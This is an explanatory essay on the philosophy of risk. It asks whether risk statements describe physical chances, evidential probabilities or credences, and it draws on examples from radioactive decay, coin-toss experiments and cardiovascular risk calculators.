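# Whether Risk Is a Feature of the World or of Our Knowledge

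## What "risk" means and where it might lie

In everyday speech, risk is the possibility, but not the certainty, that something bad will happen. Engineers, insurers, doctors and regulators put numbers on it, and since the 1970s the study of risk has grown into a large field spread over many disciplines. Philosophers ask the more basic question of what a statement of risk is about. When a surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries a 2% risk of death, the 2% might describe the patient's body and the operating theatre, the hospital's past results, or the surgeon's confidence. Calling it a risk also assumes that the patient would mind dying.

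An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes risk look like a fact about the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), he imagines a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain whether it can poison her, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison. Hansson thinks that the relationship between "risk" and "uncertainty", as people ordinarily use the words, is partly like that between "truth" and "belief".

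Just before this, though, he writes that "knowledge about risk is knowledge about lack of knowledge". Where there is a risk, something must be unknown or have an unknown outcome. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of a factory. People who knew for certain whether it would explode would have no reason to speak of a risk of explosion.

Strictly, the two remarks are compatible. Ignorance could be necessary for risk without being sufficient, and the woman with the grass snake would then be ignorant but lack whatever else risk requires. But the remarks suggest different views of how learning something affects risk. If she looks the snake up in a field guide, the risk remains zero. If an inspector at the factory discovers that the boiler will burst tonight, a certainty has replaced the risk for the inspector, though the boiler is exactly as it was. One could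 try to reconcile the remarks by saying that some outcomes are unknown because nothing in the world has settled them yet, so no field guide or inspection could reveal them. Such outcomes may exist, but it is far from obvious that a boiler bursting is one of them.

### Five senses of one word

Part of the trouble is that "risk" does several jobs. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five common meanings and illustrates them all with smoking:

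- an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer is one of the major risks that affect smokers);
- the cause of such an event (smoking is by far the most important health risk in industrialised countries);
- the probability of such an event (the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%);
- the statistical expectation value of such events (the total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have examined);
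- the fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities (the figures for smoking-related diseases are so well established that choosing whether to smoke is a "decision under risk").

If a person has a 10% probability of getting lung cancer from smoking, "the risk" can mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10%.

Tumours and cigarettes are ordinary things in the world, so the event and cause senses may seem to settle the matter. They do not quite. What makes a tumour a *risk* is the clause "may or may not occur", and that can mean either that the world leaves the matter open or that we cannot tell how it will go. The probability sense is wide open, since everything depends on what kind of probability it is. "Decision under risk" looks like a victory for knowledge, because whether a decision falls under it depends on what the decider knows. But what she knows is a probability, and the same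 question comes up about that. (Hansson adds that hardly any real decision qualifies. The clear cases are dice and coins that a textbook simply declares to be fair.)

The expectation value needs a little arithmetic. Multiply the probability of each possible bad event by a measure of its severity, and add up the products:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here each p is a probability and each c a severity, often a number of deaths. In Hansson's example, an operation has a 1% probability of an accident that would kill five people and a 2% probability of another that would kill one. The sum is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 expected deaths. Mathematicians have calculated such values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is recent. This usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, and some analysts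 now regard it as the only correct use of the word.

Others think that multiplying probability by damage discards too much information. A 1 in 1,000 probability that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 probability that 10 people die both come to one expected death, but many people would not treat them alike. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes keeping the parts separate by defining a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. In ordinary talk, people don't seem to use "risk" to mean the product either. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) compares two things that might happen on a flight, a crash and having to sit next to an irritating person. The crash could easily have the larger product, because it is so much worse, but it would be misleading, at best, to tell a passenger that there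 is a greater risk of crashing than of an irritating neighbour. When people speak of the risk *of* some event, they mostly mean how probable it is, so probability is the part to pursue here.

Hansson calls the model behind all the main varieties of technological risk analysis "objectivist expected utility". It is the expectation value with restrictions on both probability and severity. The probability must be a frequency (the share of cases in which the event happens) or a propensity (a physical set-up's tendency to produce the outcome), not merely somebody's degree of belief. The severity must be a linear function of some quantity that anyone could measure; if the quantity is deaths, each further death adds the same amount of badness. Researchers who study "risk perception" call the result "objective risk" and compare the public's "subjective risk" with it.

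The term "objective risk" assumes that risk is a feature of the world, and it makes many figures sound better founded than they are. Accident statistics may well justify the term for an airbag in a car that has been on the road for years. But most types of nuclear reactor in use have never had a serious accident, so there is no frequency to report. Analysts have to build the figure up from the probabilities of smaller failures, which takes judgement. For example, if three safety valves each fail with probability 1 in 1,000, the probability that all three fail is not one in a billion if a single fire could destroy them all. The final figure may be a very good estimate, but calling it "objective risk" hides the fact that it rests on expert judgement rather than a count of accidents.

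### A box of chocolates

The rest of this report relies mostly on four terms, and one example shows how they differ. A host offers a box of ten chocolates to a guest with a peanut allergy. Two of the ten have peanut centres, but all ten look and feel alike. The card in the lid lists five peanut centres because the factory packed the wrong card. The guest has read the card and has no reason to doubt it, but cannot imagine this host serving nuts, and so is 99% sure of getting a safe chocolate. The host shakes the box, and the guest takes a chocolate with eyes shut.

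The peanut is a *hazard*, which means it can cause harm, whether or not the harm is likely. It would still be a hazard if the box stayed shut. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the same distinction with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*.

The *chance* of picking a peanut centre is 2 in 10, or 0.2. A chance is a probability that belongs to a physical set-up and would exist even if nobody had any beliefs about it. (Whether a shaken box has real chances, or only something that resembles them, depends on one's theory of chance.) The *evidential probability* is 0.5, because what the guest has read supports the claim that the chocolate contains peanut to that degree, whatever the guest concludes from it. The guest's *credence*, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.01.

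One mouthful therefore has three probabilities, and each changes for different reasons. If someone swaps one peanut chocolate for a caramel without the guest seeing, the chance falls to 0.1 and the other two stay the same. If someone puts the right card in the lid and the guest reads it, the evidential probability drops to 0.2. The credence changes only if the guest's mind changes.

*Probability*, a textbook by the philosopher D. H. Mellor, draws the same three-way division under slightly different names. Mellor counts credences as features of the people who have them. His low credence that a horse called Pink Gin will win the Derby is more a fact about him than about the horse. Two people who know everything about the race can still disagree, which is why one will take the other's bet. Mellor also warns that the division is provisional. A chance might be just the evidential probability relative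 to all the relevant evidence anyone has or could get, and an evidential probability might be just the credence that one ought to have. These are serious proposals, but even stating them requires distinguishing the three terms.

### The second snake

These terms help with the reverse of the grass snake case, where the danger is real but the person doesn't know about it. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was a risk to reach inside, the man would say, "Of course not." Anyone who knew about the snake would call it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that attempts to identify an "absolute risk" always arrive at someone else's perceived risk.

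One person fears a harmless animal and the other reaches unafraid towards a dangerous one. In both stories we side with the onlooker who knows about the snake. For Hansson the onlooker has the facts right, whereas for Kaplan and Garrick she has another point of view, so it is not obvious why the man at the mailbox should prefer hers to his own. The natural reply is that she has better evidence, which seems correct but appeals to something other than what either of them thinks.

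The real case shows the gap more clearly. The man was evidently Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had been fighting the violent organisation Synanon in court. As Goffard (2024) recounts it, Morantz came home on 10 October 1978 thinking about the World Series, saw an object through the grill of his mail slot, and thought it might be a scarf. He opened the lid and found a rattlesnake four and a half feet long. Somebody had removed its rattles so that he would not hear it. Kaplan and Garrick's version leaves out that Morantz knew very well how dangerous his opponents were and had warned his neighbours to look out for strangers. His credence that the thing in the slot would hurt him was apparently close to zero, but his evidence surely supported a higher probability, though still a modest one. Removing the rattles changed only his evidence, because the snake was just as venomous without them.

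"Relative to the observer" therefore covers two ideas, which Kaplan and Garrick do not distinguish. They define probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, a degree of belief or a state of confidence, as if these were the same. Then they quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who calls probability subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, but objective because two beings with the same background knowledge must assign the same number. Jaynes is describing evidential probability. Degrees of belief need not agree in this way, as the example of the guest with the chocolates shows.

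### Four answers

The candidates can now be put briefly.

- Risk is chance: a statement of risk describes how strongly a physical set-up tends towards the bad outcome, whether or not anyone knows it.
- Risk is evidential probability: the statement describes how far a body of evidence supports the claim that the bad outcome will happen or has happened.
- Risk is credence: the statement expresses how confident somebody is of the bad outcome.
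- Risk is a relation to what people value: nothing is a risk until it threatens something that somebody cares about.

For the guest, the first three give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01. The last gives no number, but it implies that the same box, with the same chance of peanut, poses no risk to a guest without the allergy. Kaplan and Garrick describe an heir who does not yet know whether he will inherit one million dollars or two. He is uncertain, but one would hardly say he faces a risk. Hansson observes that a tourist hoping for sun speaks of the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought speaks of the "chance" of it. In *Risk: Objective or Subjective, Facts or Values* (2010), he argues that risk is laden with both facts and values.

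Some philosophers doubt that risk is a matter of probability at all. On the modal account, a bad event is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to happen. On the normic theory, risk depends on how abnormal the event would be. Smith (2026) defends the normic theory against recent critics in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*.

Evidential probability does not fit comfortably under either "the world" or "our knowledge". Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), uses the example of a criminal investigation, in which there may be a fact about how strongly the available evidence supports each suspect's guilt. Neither physics nor the detectives' opinions determine that fact, since the butler either did it or did not, and the detectives may all be misreading the evidence. Mellor gives another example of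 a probability that is not a chance. Astronomical data make it very probable that the universe had a beginning, but if it did, there was never a time at which it had some chance of not having one.

If risk is evidential probability, then a risk statement can be objectively right or wrong and still depend on what somebody knows. Ebert and colleagues interpret ordinary risk judgements this way. They take "There's a high risk of food poisoning at this restaurant" to include an unspoken "given our evidence", where the evidence is usually the speaker's. On this reading, the allergic guest is wrong about the risk, and the correct answer would have been 0.5, even though that is not the chance.

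The weak point is the source of the probabilities. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose account Hájek sets out, starts from a probability distribution P that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. He takes the probability of a hypothesis h on evidence e to be P(h | e), the probability that this distribution gives h conditional on e. He declines to say how to measure the starting distribution. James Joyce doubts that such probabilities exist. Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926 about the closely related idea of logical probability, said he could not see the supposed relations between evidence and hypothesis, and that people who thought they could did not agree with one another.

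Treating the possibilities as equally likely does not always help when the evidence favours none of them. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Someone who believes in evidential probability can reply that such thin evidence supports only a range, not a single number. That reply seems fair, but it means that, on this view, "the risk" of some dangers will not be a number.

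## A decaying atom and a tossed coin: chance in the physical world

Radioactive decay is the usual candidate for a harmful event that nothing in the world has settled in advance. Caesium-137, for example, forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor. Each atom eventually emits an electron and becomes barium-137, and usually a gamma ray follows. According to the BIPM webinar *Nuclear data evaluation for radionuclide metrology* (2024), caesium-137 has a half-life of around 30 years and is one of the most significant contaminants that remain after a nuclear disaster.

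A half-life of 30 years means that an atom has a probability of 1/2 of lasting that long. Getting from there to a figure for one year takes one more fact, which is that caesium atoms do not age. An atom that has lain in the soil since 1986 is no more likely to decay this year than one that formed last week. Surviving 30 years therefore amounts to surviving a single year 30 times over, with the same chance s each time:

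s³⁰ = 1/2, so s = (1/2)^(1/30) ≈ 0.977

The chance that the atom decays within the year is 1 − s, or about 2.3%. (Dividing 50% by 30 gives 1.7%, which is too low. It would be right if equal numbers of atoms decayed every year, but the numbers fall as the stock shrinks, so the first year takes more than an average share.)

The assumption that atoms do not age has good support. *Measurement of the 134Cs half-life in support of the exponential-decay law* reports on two samples of caesium-134 that physicists monitored for 12 years, nearly six half-lives. The samples' activity followed the predicted curve throughout. The physicists found a yearly ripple of about 0.005%, but it almost disappeared when they corrected for air humidity.

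A steady rate of decay could still reflect our ignorance. A fairly steady share of sixty-year-olds die each year too, and we assume that they already differed from those who live, in their arteries for instance, even if no doctor has looked. In textbook quantum mechanics, there is no such difference between caesium atoms. Two of them can have exactly the same quantum state, which is the fullest description the theory allows, and one can decay tonight while the other lasts another century. On this view, an atom's 2.3% chance of decaying within a year would remain even if we knew everything there is to know about it.

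Not every physicist accepts this. *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (Scientific American, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 *Nature* survey that asked more than 1,100 researchers, most of them physicists, what quantum mechanics means. The largest group, 36%, favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, whose founders held that a particle's properties really are unfixed until someone measures them. Another 17% chose "epistemic" views, on which the quantum state describes information and not the atom. The 15% who preferred many worlds hold that the atom both decays and survives, in different branches of the universe, so nothing happens by chance. Bohmian mechanics, with 7%, restores determinism by giving particles definite positions at all times. On that view the 2.3% reflects ignorance of where the particles started, though the theory implies that nobody could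 ever learn enough to improve on the figure. Only about 4% chose theories in which quantum states collapse at random by themselves, although these fit the idea of chance most neatly.

Experiments have narrowed these options but have not shown which is right. Tests based on John Bell's work in the 1960s allow for hidden details that fix the outcome only if distant things can influence one another. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, doubts that the standard theory contains chances, since its central equation is deterministic. Textbooks add a rule for turning quantum states into probabilities of measurement results, and physicists disagree about what that rule describes. Physicists on every side would still give 2.3% for the atom, so the case for calling it a chance is strong but depends on an open question in physics.

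### What a chance tells us to believe

Philosophers agree more about how chances should guide belief than about what chances are. David Lewis drew on this agreement in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), which opens with questions about a coin due to be tossed at noon. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 50% should be 50% confident of heads. Her confidence should stay at 50% if she learns that the coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses but remains sure that the chance this time is 50%, because the old tosses bear on the new one only through what they suggest about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin fell heads, she should be nearly certain of heads, even though she still thinks the chance just before noon was 50%.

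Lewis generalised these answers into what he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x

Here A is the claim that some event happens, X is the claim that the chance of A at a time t is x, and E is any other evidence that is admissible at t. C stands for the credences of a reasonable person who does not yet have any evidence. In words, anyone who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no inadmissible evidence, should believe to degree x that it will happen.

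Evidence is admissible if it affects what we should believe about the outcome only by affecting what we should believe about its chance. Lewis had no exact definition, but he counted nearly everything about the past as admissible, including the smallest details of the coin and the tosser's hand. The witness's report is inadmissible because it is direct evidence of the outcome.

The principle also covers people who are unsure of the chance. In Lewis's example, someone gives 27% credence to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Her credence in heads should be the weighted average:

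0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

Anyone sure of the physics should be 2.3% confident that the caesium atom will decay within the year, and nothing she could learn about its history should change that. Lewis called this resistance to new evidence *resilience*. The allergic guest's 0.5 had very little resilience, because one look at the right card would have changed that number.

### Three accounts of the 2.3%

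One way to explain the 2.3% is as a frequency. In the 19th century, John Venn held that a probability is the share of actual cases in which something happens. On this view, the 2.3% is the share of caesium-137 atoms that decay within a year. In large samples, the probability and the observed share agree very closely. A gram of caesium-137 contains about 4.4 × 10²¹ atoms, of which about 10²⁰ decay in the first year. If the atoms decay independently, the count will typically differ from its expected value by about one part in ten billion.

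Small numbers of atoms are a problem for frequentism. If the universe contained a single caesium-137 atom, the share decaying in its first year would be either 0 or 1, whatever the laws of physics were. And no finite collection of atoms could give exactly 1 − (1/2)^(1/30), because that number is irrational and a share of a finite collection is always a ratio of whole numbers. Some later frequentists therefore turned to the share that atoms *would* approach if the series continued forever. Lewis replied that there is no single series that would result, because countless series with different frequencies might, each with some chance of occurring.

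Richard von Mises, who defended the infinite version, accepted a startling consequence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to a single person. That would make nonsense of much of what people ask their doctors. It seems better to treat frequencies as evidence about chances, and with a gram of caesium the evidence is about as good as evidence gets. (A frequency also depends on which cases one counts together, which causes far more trouble with patients than with atoms.)

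Karl Popper wanted to explain what it means to say that a single radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that such a probability is a *propensity*, a tendency of the whole experimental arrangement to produce outcomes with a certain long-run frequency. In later work he dropped the reference to long-run frequency and attributed the tendency to a particular situation. On that version, the atom would have a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years even if it were the only atom of its kind.

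Critics complain that this names the number without explaining it, as in Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive virtue". Schwarz presses a harder version. If a basic physical quantity, alongside mass and charge, attaches numbers to possible events, why should a reasonable person's confidence follow those numbers? We cannot inspect the quantity to see whether events with high values tend to happen. Physicists infer it from frequencies, and that inference relies on the link between chance and confidence that needs explaining.

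Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty in 1985, which implies that some ordinary risks are not propensities, even if propensities exist. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient, because causes do not run backwards. Yet the probability that someone with a positive test is ill, which is the risk the patient wants to hear about, makes sense and can be calculated from other probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

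On Lewis's own account, chances summarise the pattern of events, whereas on the propensity theory they produce it. A list of when every atom, past and future, decays would be unusable, but it could be compressed enormously by giving a single half-life for each kind of atom. Lewis compared theories by their simplicity, their strength (how much information they give about the world) and their fit (how probable they make the actual course of events). The chances are the probabilities in the theory that does best by these standards.

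Schwarz illustrates the competition between theories with a world that consists of ten coin tosses, which come out 0111000011. A theory on which 0 and 1 are equally probable gives this sequence a probability of about 0.001. A rival that makes the probability of a 1 nine in ten gives it only about 0.000006. A third theory, on which each toss tends to repeat the last result, gives it 0.002 but is less simple. The best theory is debatable with so few events, but it would be clear with all the caesium in the universe. This account of chance also covers a lone atom of some rare kind, which can get its chance from a wider law about atoms.

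It is easier to see why credences should follow chances of this sort, since they reflect what actually happens, but they may reflect it too closely. If the ten tosses all come out 1, the best summary of that world is "always 1", so the chance of a 1 there is not 1/2. Someone who is certain that the chance is 1/2 must therefore rule out a run of ten 1s, yet under the Principal Principle her credence in that run should be 1/1,024. Lewis called this problem the "Big Bad Bug". In 1994 he and Ned Hall separately repaired the principle by requiring credences to match what the chances are *on the assumption that they are the chances*, and on that assumption the run of 1s has a chance of 0. In a world with as many events as ours, the repair hardly ever changes the required credence.

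The repair does not help those who feel that chances should not depend on outcomes at all. A coin with a 90% chance of heads could surely, with very bad luck, land heads only 517 times in 1,000. If those were the only tosses ever made, Lewis would have to deny that their chance of heads was 90%. Schwarz also concedes that the standards for a good summary come from us, so chance picks out something objective but "nothing objectively special". Even so, of the three accounts, Lewis's best explains why someone standing next to the caesium should care about its chances.

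### A coin in the air

Lewis thought that coin tosses also involve real chances, because air resistance depends partly on the random making and breaking of chemical bonds. That influence must be very small. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. In practice, the randomness comes from differences in how people toss the coin.

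In 1986, the mathematician Joseph Keller worked out how spin and upward speed determine the result of a toss, for an ideal coin that turns end over end and lands without bouncing. Suppose the coin starts heads up and stays in the air for half a second. At 38 turns a second it makes 19 full turns and lands heads. At 39 turns a second it makes 19½ and lands tails. As the spin rate increases, the result alternates between heads and tails in bands one turn per second wide. Upward speed matters in the same way, because it determines how long the coin is in the air.

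People can't ordinarily control a coin's spin to one part in 39. A person's tosses will be spread over many of the alternating bands of spin that give heads or tails, and about half will land heads, almost regardless of the shape of the spread. If the spins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of just one turn per second, the probability of heads stays within half a percentage point of 50%, wherever the curve is centred. With twice that spread, the difference from 50% is far too small to measure. The probability would be far from 50% only if the spread had spikes that matched the bands. Keller's coin is exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin, as Physics Today (2011) points out, but it gets close to fair very quickly as speed and spin increase.

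Real coins also wobble, an effect that Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery analysed in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007). In a perfect toss, an imaginary arrow standing straight up from the face that starts on top sweeps round a full vertical circle and spends half its time pointing above the horizontal. In a wobbly toss, the arrow traces a smaller, tilted circle. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains that this circle usually lies more on the starting side, so the coin spends more of its flight with that side up. The three mathematicians used high-speed film and coins with ribbons attached to measure how much people's tosses wobble, and predicted that a coin should land as it started about 51% of the time.

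According to Su's *Are Coins Fair?*, it takes about 250,000 tosses to tell a 51% chance from a 50% chance. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 for *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 kinds, some of them at events lasting up to 12 hours. They filmed themselves tossing in sequences of about 100. They picked the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, and began each new toss from the side that had just come up.

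The coins landed on the side they started from 178,079 times, a rate of 50.8% (95% interval 50.6% to 50.9%). Heads came up in 50.0% of tosses, so the coins had no detectable bias toward either face. Same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across tossers, and an analysis that allows for these differences gives an overall rate of 51.0%, with a wider interval of 50.5% to 51.5%. The bias shrank as people tossed more, perhaps because practice made their tosses steadier, though tiredness or waning attention could have contributed. The tossers knew the hypothesis and could in theory have tossed in ways that favoured it. Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely, and the rate is still 50.6% without the four people with the highest rates.

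The bias is small, but they estimate that knowing the starting side would have been worth about $95,000 on average to a game-show contestant who staked $5 million on one toss.

### Does the coin have a chance?

The same toss has several probabilities of landing heads, depending on what we know. If we do not know which side starts on top, the probability is 50%. If we know that heads starts on top, it rises to 51%, and it may be as high as 60% if we also know that the tosser is the one of the 48 whose coins wobble most. For someone who knew the exact speed, spin and tilt, it would be 0 or 1, or very close to one of them.

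Lewis would say that if a coin is deterministic, its chance of landing heads is either 0 or 1. The laws and the exact state of everything just before the toss settle how it lands, and the Principal Principle counts all of that as admissible evidence. Popper also held that chance and determinism are incompatible. Other philosophers find it just as obvious that coins have chances whatever the laws are like. Barry Loewer argues that the best summary of a deterministic universe might include a probability distribution over its possible starting states, because this would convey a lot of information about gases and gambling while adding little complexity. Handfield and Wilson (2014) allow a whole spectrum of chances for one event, depending on how finely we describe the evidence. That fits the coin tosses, but it also means that "the chance of heads" is incomplete until we specify how much detail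 to leave out. The textbook theory of the caesium atom doesn't require that choice.

The Italian actuary and mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected chances altogether. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, explains that de Finetti meant by this famous line only that probability is not an objective property of the world. For de Finetti, probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, provided those beliefs fit together.

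He also had an explanation of why we talk as if coins had chances. Suppose that someone cares only about how many heads a series of tosses contains and not about their order, so that HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable to her. De Finetti called such a series *exchangeable*. He proved in 1931 that, if the series could go on indefinitely, her probability for any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads must have the form

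∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p)

with p running from 0 to 1. This is exactly what she would get if she believed that the coin had a fixed but unknown chance p of heads, and F described her uncertainty about it. She can therefore reason like a believer in chance without believing in anything except her own opinions.

De Finetti's theorem starts from a person's judgement that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, and that judgement may be wrong. Anyone who judged same-side landings exchangeable before the 350,757 tosses would have missed the fall in the bias as people practised. De Finetti's followers can say that this person should have had other opinions. They have more difficulty explaining what the person was wrong about, since the natural answer is how people toss coins.

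E. T. Jaynes, the physicist whom Kaplan and Garrick quoted, made a related accusation, that people who speak of a coin's probability of heads commit a "mind projection fallacy" by mistaking their own ignorance for a property of the coin. Someone who understands how spinning bodies move can learn to toss a coin with just enough wobble to keep the same side up, and for that person the probability is no longer 50%. The tosser with a rate of 60% is a mild and probably accidental example. Jaynes was plainly right that the 50% is not a property of the coin. He also extended the charge to quantum physics, where it is much harder to defend. Anyone who claims that the caesium atom's 2.3% chance of decay reflects only our ignorance has to suppose hidden causes that nobody has found, and Bell's work restricts what those causes could be like.

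The statistician David Spiegelhalter has restated de Finetti's view, but with large exceptions. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), he argues that practically every probability anyone uses is constructed from judgement, and that most are not even estimates of a true value. There is no "probability-ometer" to check a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. He likes to ask an audience for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they say "50–50". He then tosses it, peeks, covers it and asks for *their* probability. They grudgingly repeat "50–50", although the outcome is now settled and they just don't know it. Sometimes the coin has two heads, and their first answer was based only on trust in him.

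However, he sets the quantum world aside and allows a "pseudo-objective" probability for coins, dice, roulette wheels, gases and the shuffling of genes, so both examples in this section are among his exceptions. His argument is mainly about the probabilities given for the economy, the climate or one man's heart attack, where he doubts there is any underlying tendency to estimate.

Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, uses an idea that goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré to explain how a probability might deserve the label "pseudo-objective". Suppose two people disagree about how fast a coin will spin, one expecting about 36 turns a second and the other about 40. Speeds that give heads alternate with speeds that give tails, so as long as neither person is sure of the speed to within a turn or so, both arrive at a probability of about 50%. Myrvold calls the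 result an *epistemic chance*. It depends on somebody's initial credences, but the physics of the coin makes nearly all reasonable ones lead to the same answer. A review of Myrvold's *Beyond Chance and Credence* stresses that such a chance requires both our state of knowledge and facts about the dynamics. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, builds a similar theory on the credences that are reasonable before any evidence.

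This seems about right for the coin. We can grant Jaynes that someone with exact knowledge of the toss would no longer give heads a probability of one half. But the figure is not a matter of taste, since a person who gave heads 80% on an ordinary toss would be mistaken about how thumbs flip coins and how coins spin. Whether to call the half a chance is then partly a choice of words, as long as we remember that it leaves out the exact details of the toss.

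The atom supports the view that some risks rest on chances. People who live on soil contaminated with caesium-137 are exposed to its decays whether or not they have heard of radioactivity. But Spiegelhalter's covered coin shows why we can't infer that every risk is like this. Suppose a gambler has staked his house on tails. While the coin is in the air, philosophers can argue about whether heads has a chance of one half. That argument ends once the coin lies under the hand, because on Lewis's view the past has no chance of being otherwise, so the chance of heads is now 0 or 1. But the gambler has not seen the coin, and he would hardly accept that his house is no longer at risk.

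## A patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack

Suppose that Joan is a 66-year-old white American woman. Her total cholesterol is 220 milligrams per decilitre, of which 50 is HDL (the "good" kind), and her systolic blood pressure, the upper of the two readings, is 140. She has healthy kidneys and no diabetes, does not smoke, and takes nothing for her blood pressure or cholesterol. Her doctor is wondering whether to offer her a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and wants to know her risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. (The calculators count the two together, so "heart attack" is short for either in what follows.)

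American doctors have two calculators for this. The older one, the Pooled Cohort Equations, comes from studies that followed thousands of people for years and recorded who fell ill. It gives each of Joan's measurements a weight, adds them up and compares the total with the average for white women:

risk = 1 − 0.9665^(eˢ)

Here 0.9665 is the estimated share of white women with average measurements who go ten years without a heart attack, and s is Joan's total minus the average. Her s is about 0.89, so her risk is 8.0%.

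The American Heart Association introduced the newer calculator, PREVENT, in 2023 and based it on data from more than three million adults. It puts Joan's ten-year risk at 5.5%.

The older equations also use race as an input. If Joan were Black with the same measurements, those equations would put her risk at 11.6%, while PREVENT would still put it at 5.5%. PREVENT's designers left race out because, as *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* explains, the scientific consensus is that racial differences in heart disease have social rather than biological causes.

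The choice of calculator affects treatment. The 2018 American cholesterol guideline recommended using the Pooled Cohort Equations and broadly recommended statins from a risk of 7.5% upwards. Joan is above that threshold at 8.0% and below it at 5.5%. The 2026 guideline uses PREVENT. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* applied both calculators to 50,123 adults who had visited Vanderbilt primary care clinics in 2023. The same people had an average risk of 7.5% with the older equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. Among the 36,430 who were not taking statins, PREVENT cut the number eligible by 78.2%, which helps explain why some doctors have discussed lowering the threshold.

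### Too many groups

The 8.0% is roughly how often white women with Joan's measurements had heart attacks in the older studies. Few women match her exactly, so a formula smooths the frequencies. But Joan belongs to many other groups. She swims every morning, and her father had a heart attack at 52. Neither calculator uses exercise or family history. Heart attacks are presumably rarer among daily swimmers than among 66-year-old women in general, and more common among people whose fathers had them young. If Joan's risk is the frequency in a group she belongs to, she seems to have a different risk for each group. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. A reference class is the group of similar cases from which we take a frequency.

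Choosing the narrowest group, the one that takes account of everything about Joan, doesn't solve the problem, because only Joan has all of her characteristics, and in a group of one the frequency of heart attacks will be either 0 or 1. Counting only characteristics that affect the heart, and ignoring ones like her surname, would help. But if the world is deterministic, those characteristics include the exact state of every artery and everything that will later act on it. Anyone who matched Joan in all of them would have the same outcome, so the frequency would again be 0 or 1. The problem is much less serious for caesium atoms, because on the textbook theory there is nothing further to sort them by.

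We therefore have to stop narrowing the reference class somewhere, and the reasons for stopping are not always about frequencies. The social origin of racial differences in rates of illness may be a good reason to keep race out of a medical calculator, even though the differences still exist.

We usually stop where the data run out. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines the owner of a pit bull called Faustus who wants to know how likely the dog is to hurt somebody on an hour's walk. National statistics suggest a probability of 0.00000137. The owner multiplies this by ten because of the breed and by two because the neighbourhood is crowded. He divides by five because he is experienced with dogs, by two because Faustus is good-natured, and by two again because Faustus is on a leash. These guesses cancel out, so he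 ends up back at the national average. If pit bulls are a thousand times as dangerous as other dogs, his answer is a hundred times too low.

Burri takes a probability to be the credence that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have given the available evidence. She argues that such a reasoner would often refuse to give a number for one person. She points out that this is not quite the reference-class problem, because we may agree on which factors matter even though nobody has measured their effects.

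Sometimes we can manage without a number. If Lisa has years of experience with dogs and walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside, everything about her case makes it safer than average, so the average is at least an upper limit on her risk. Joan's case is harder because her swimming suggests a lower risk and her father's history a higher one. Her doctor also can't withhold judgement, since not prescribing a statin is a decision too. But Burri's argument does show that 5.5% describes a group much more precisely than it describes Joan.

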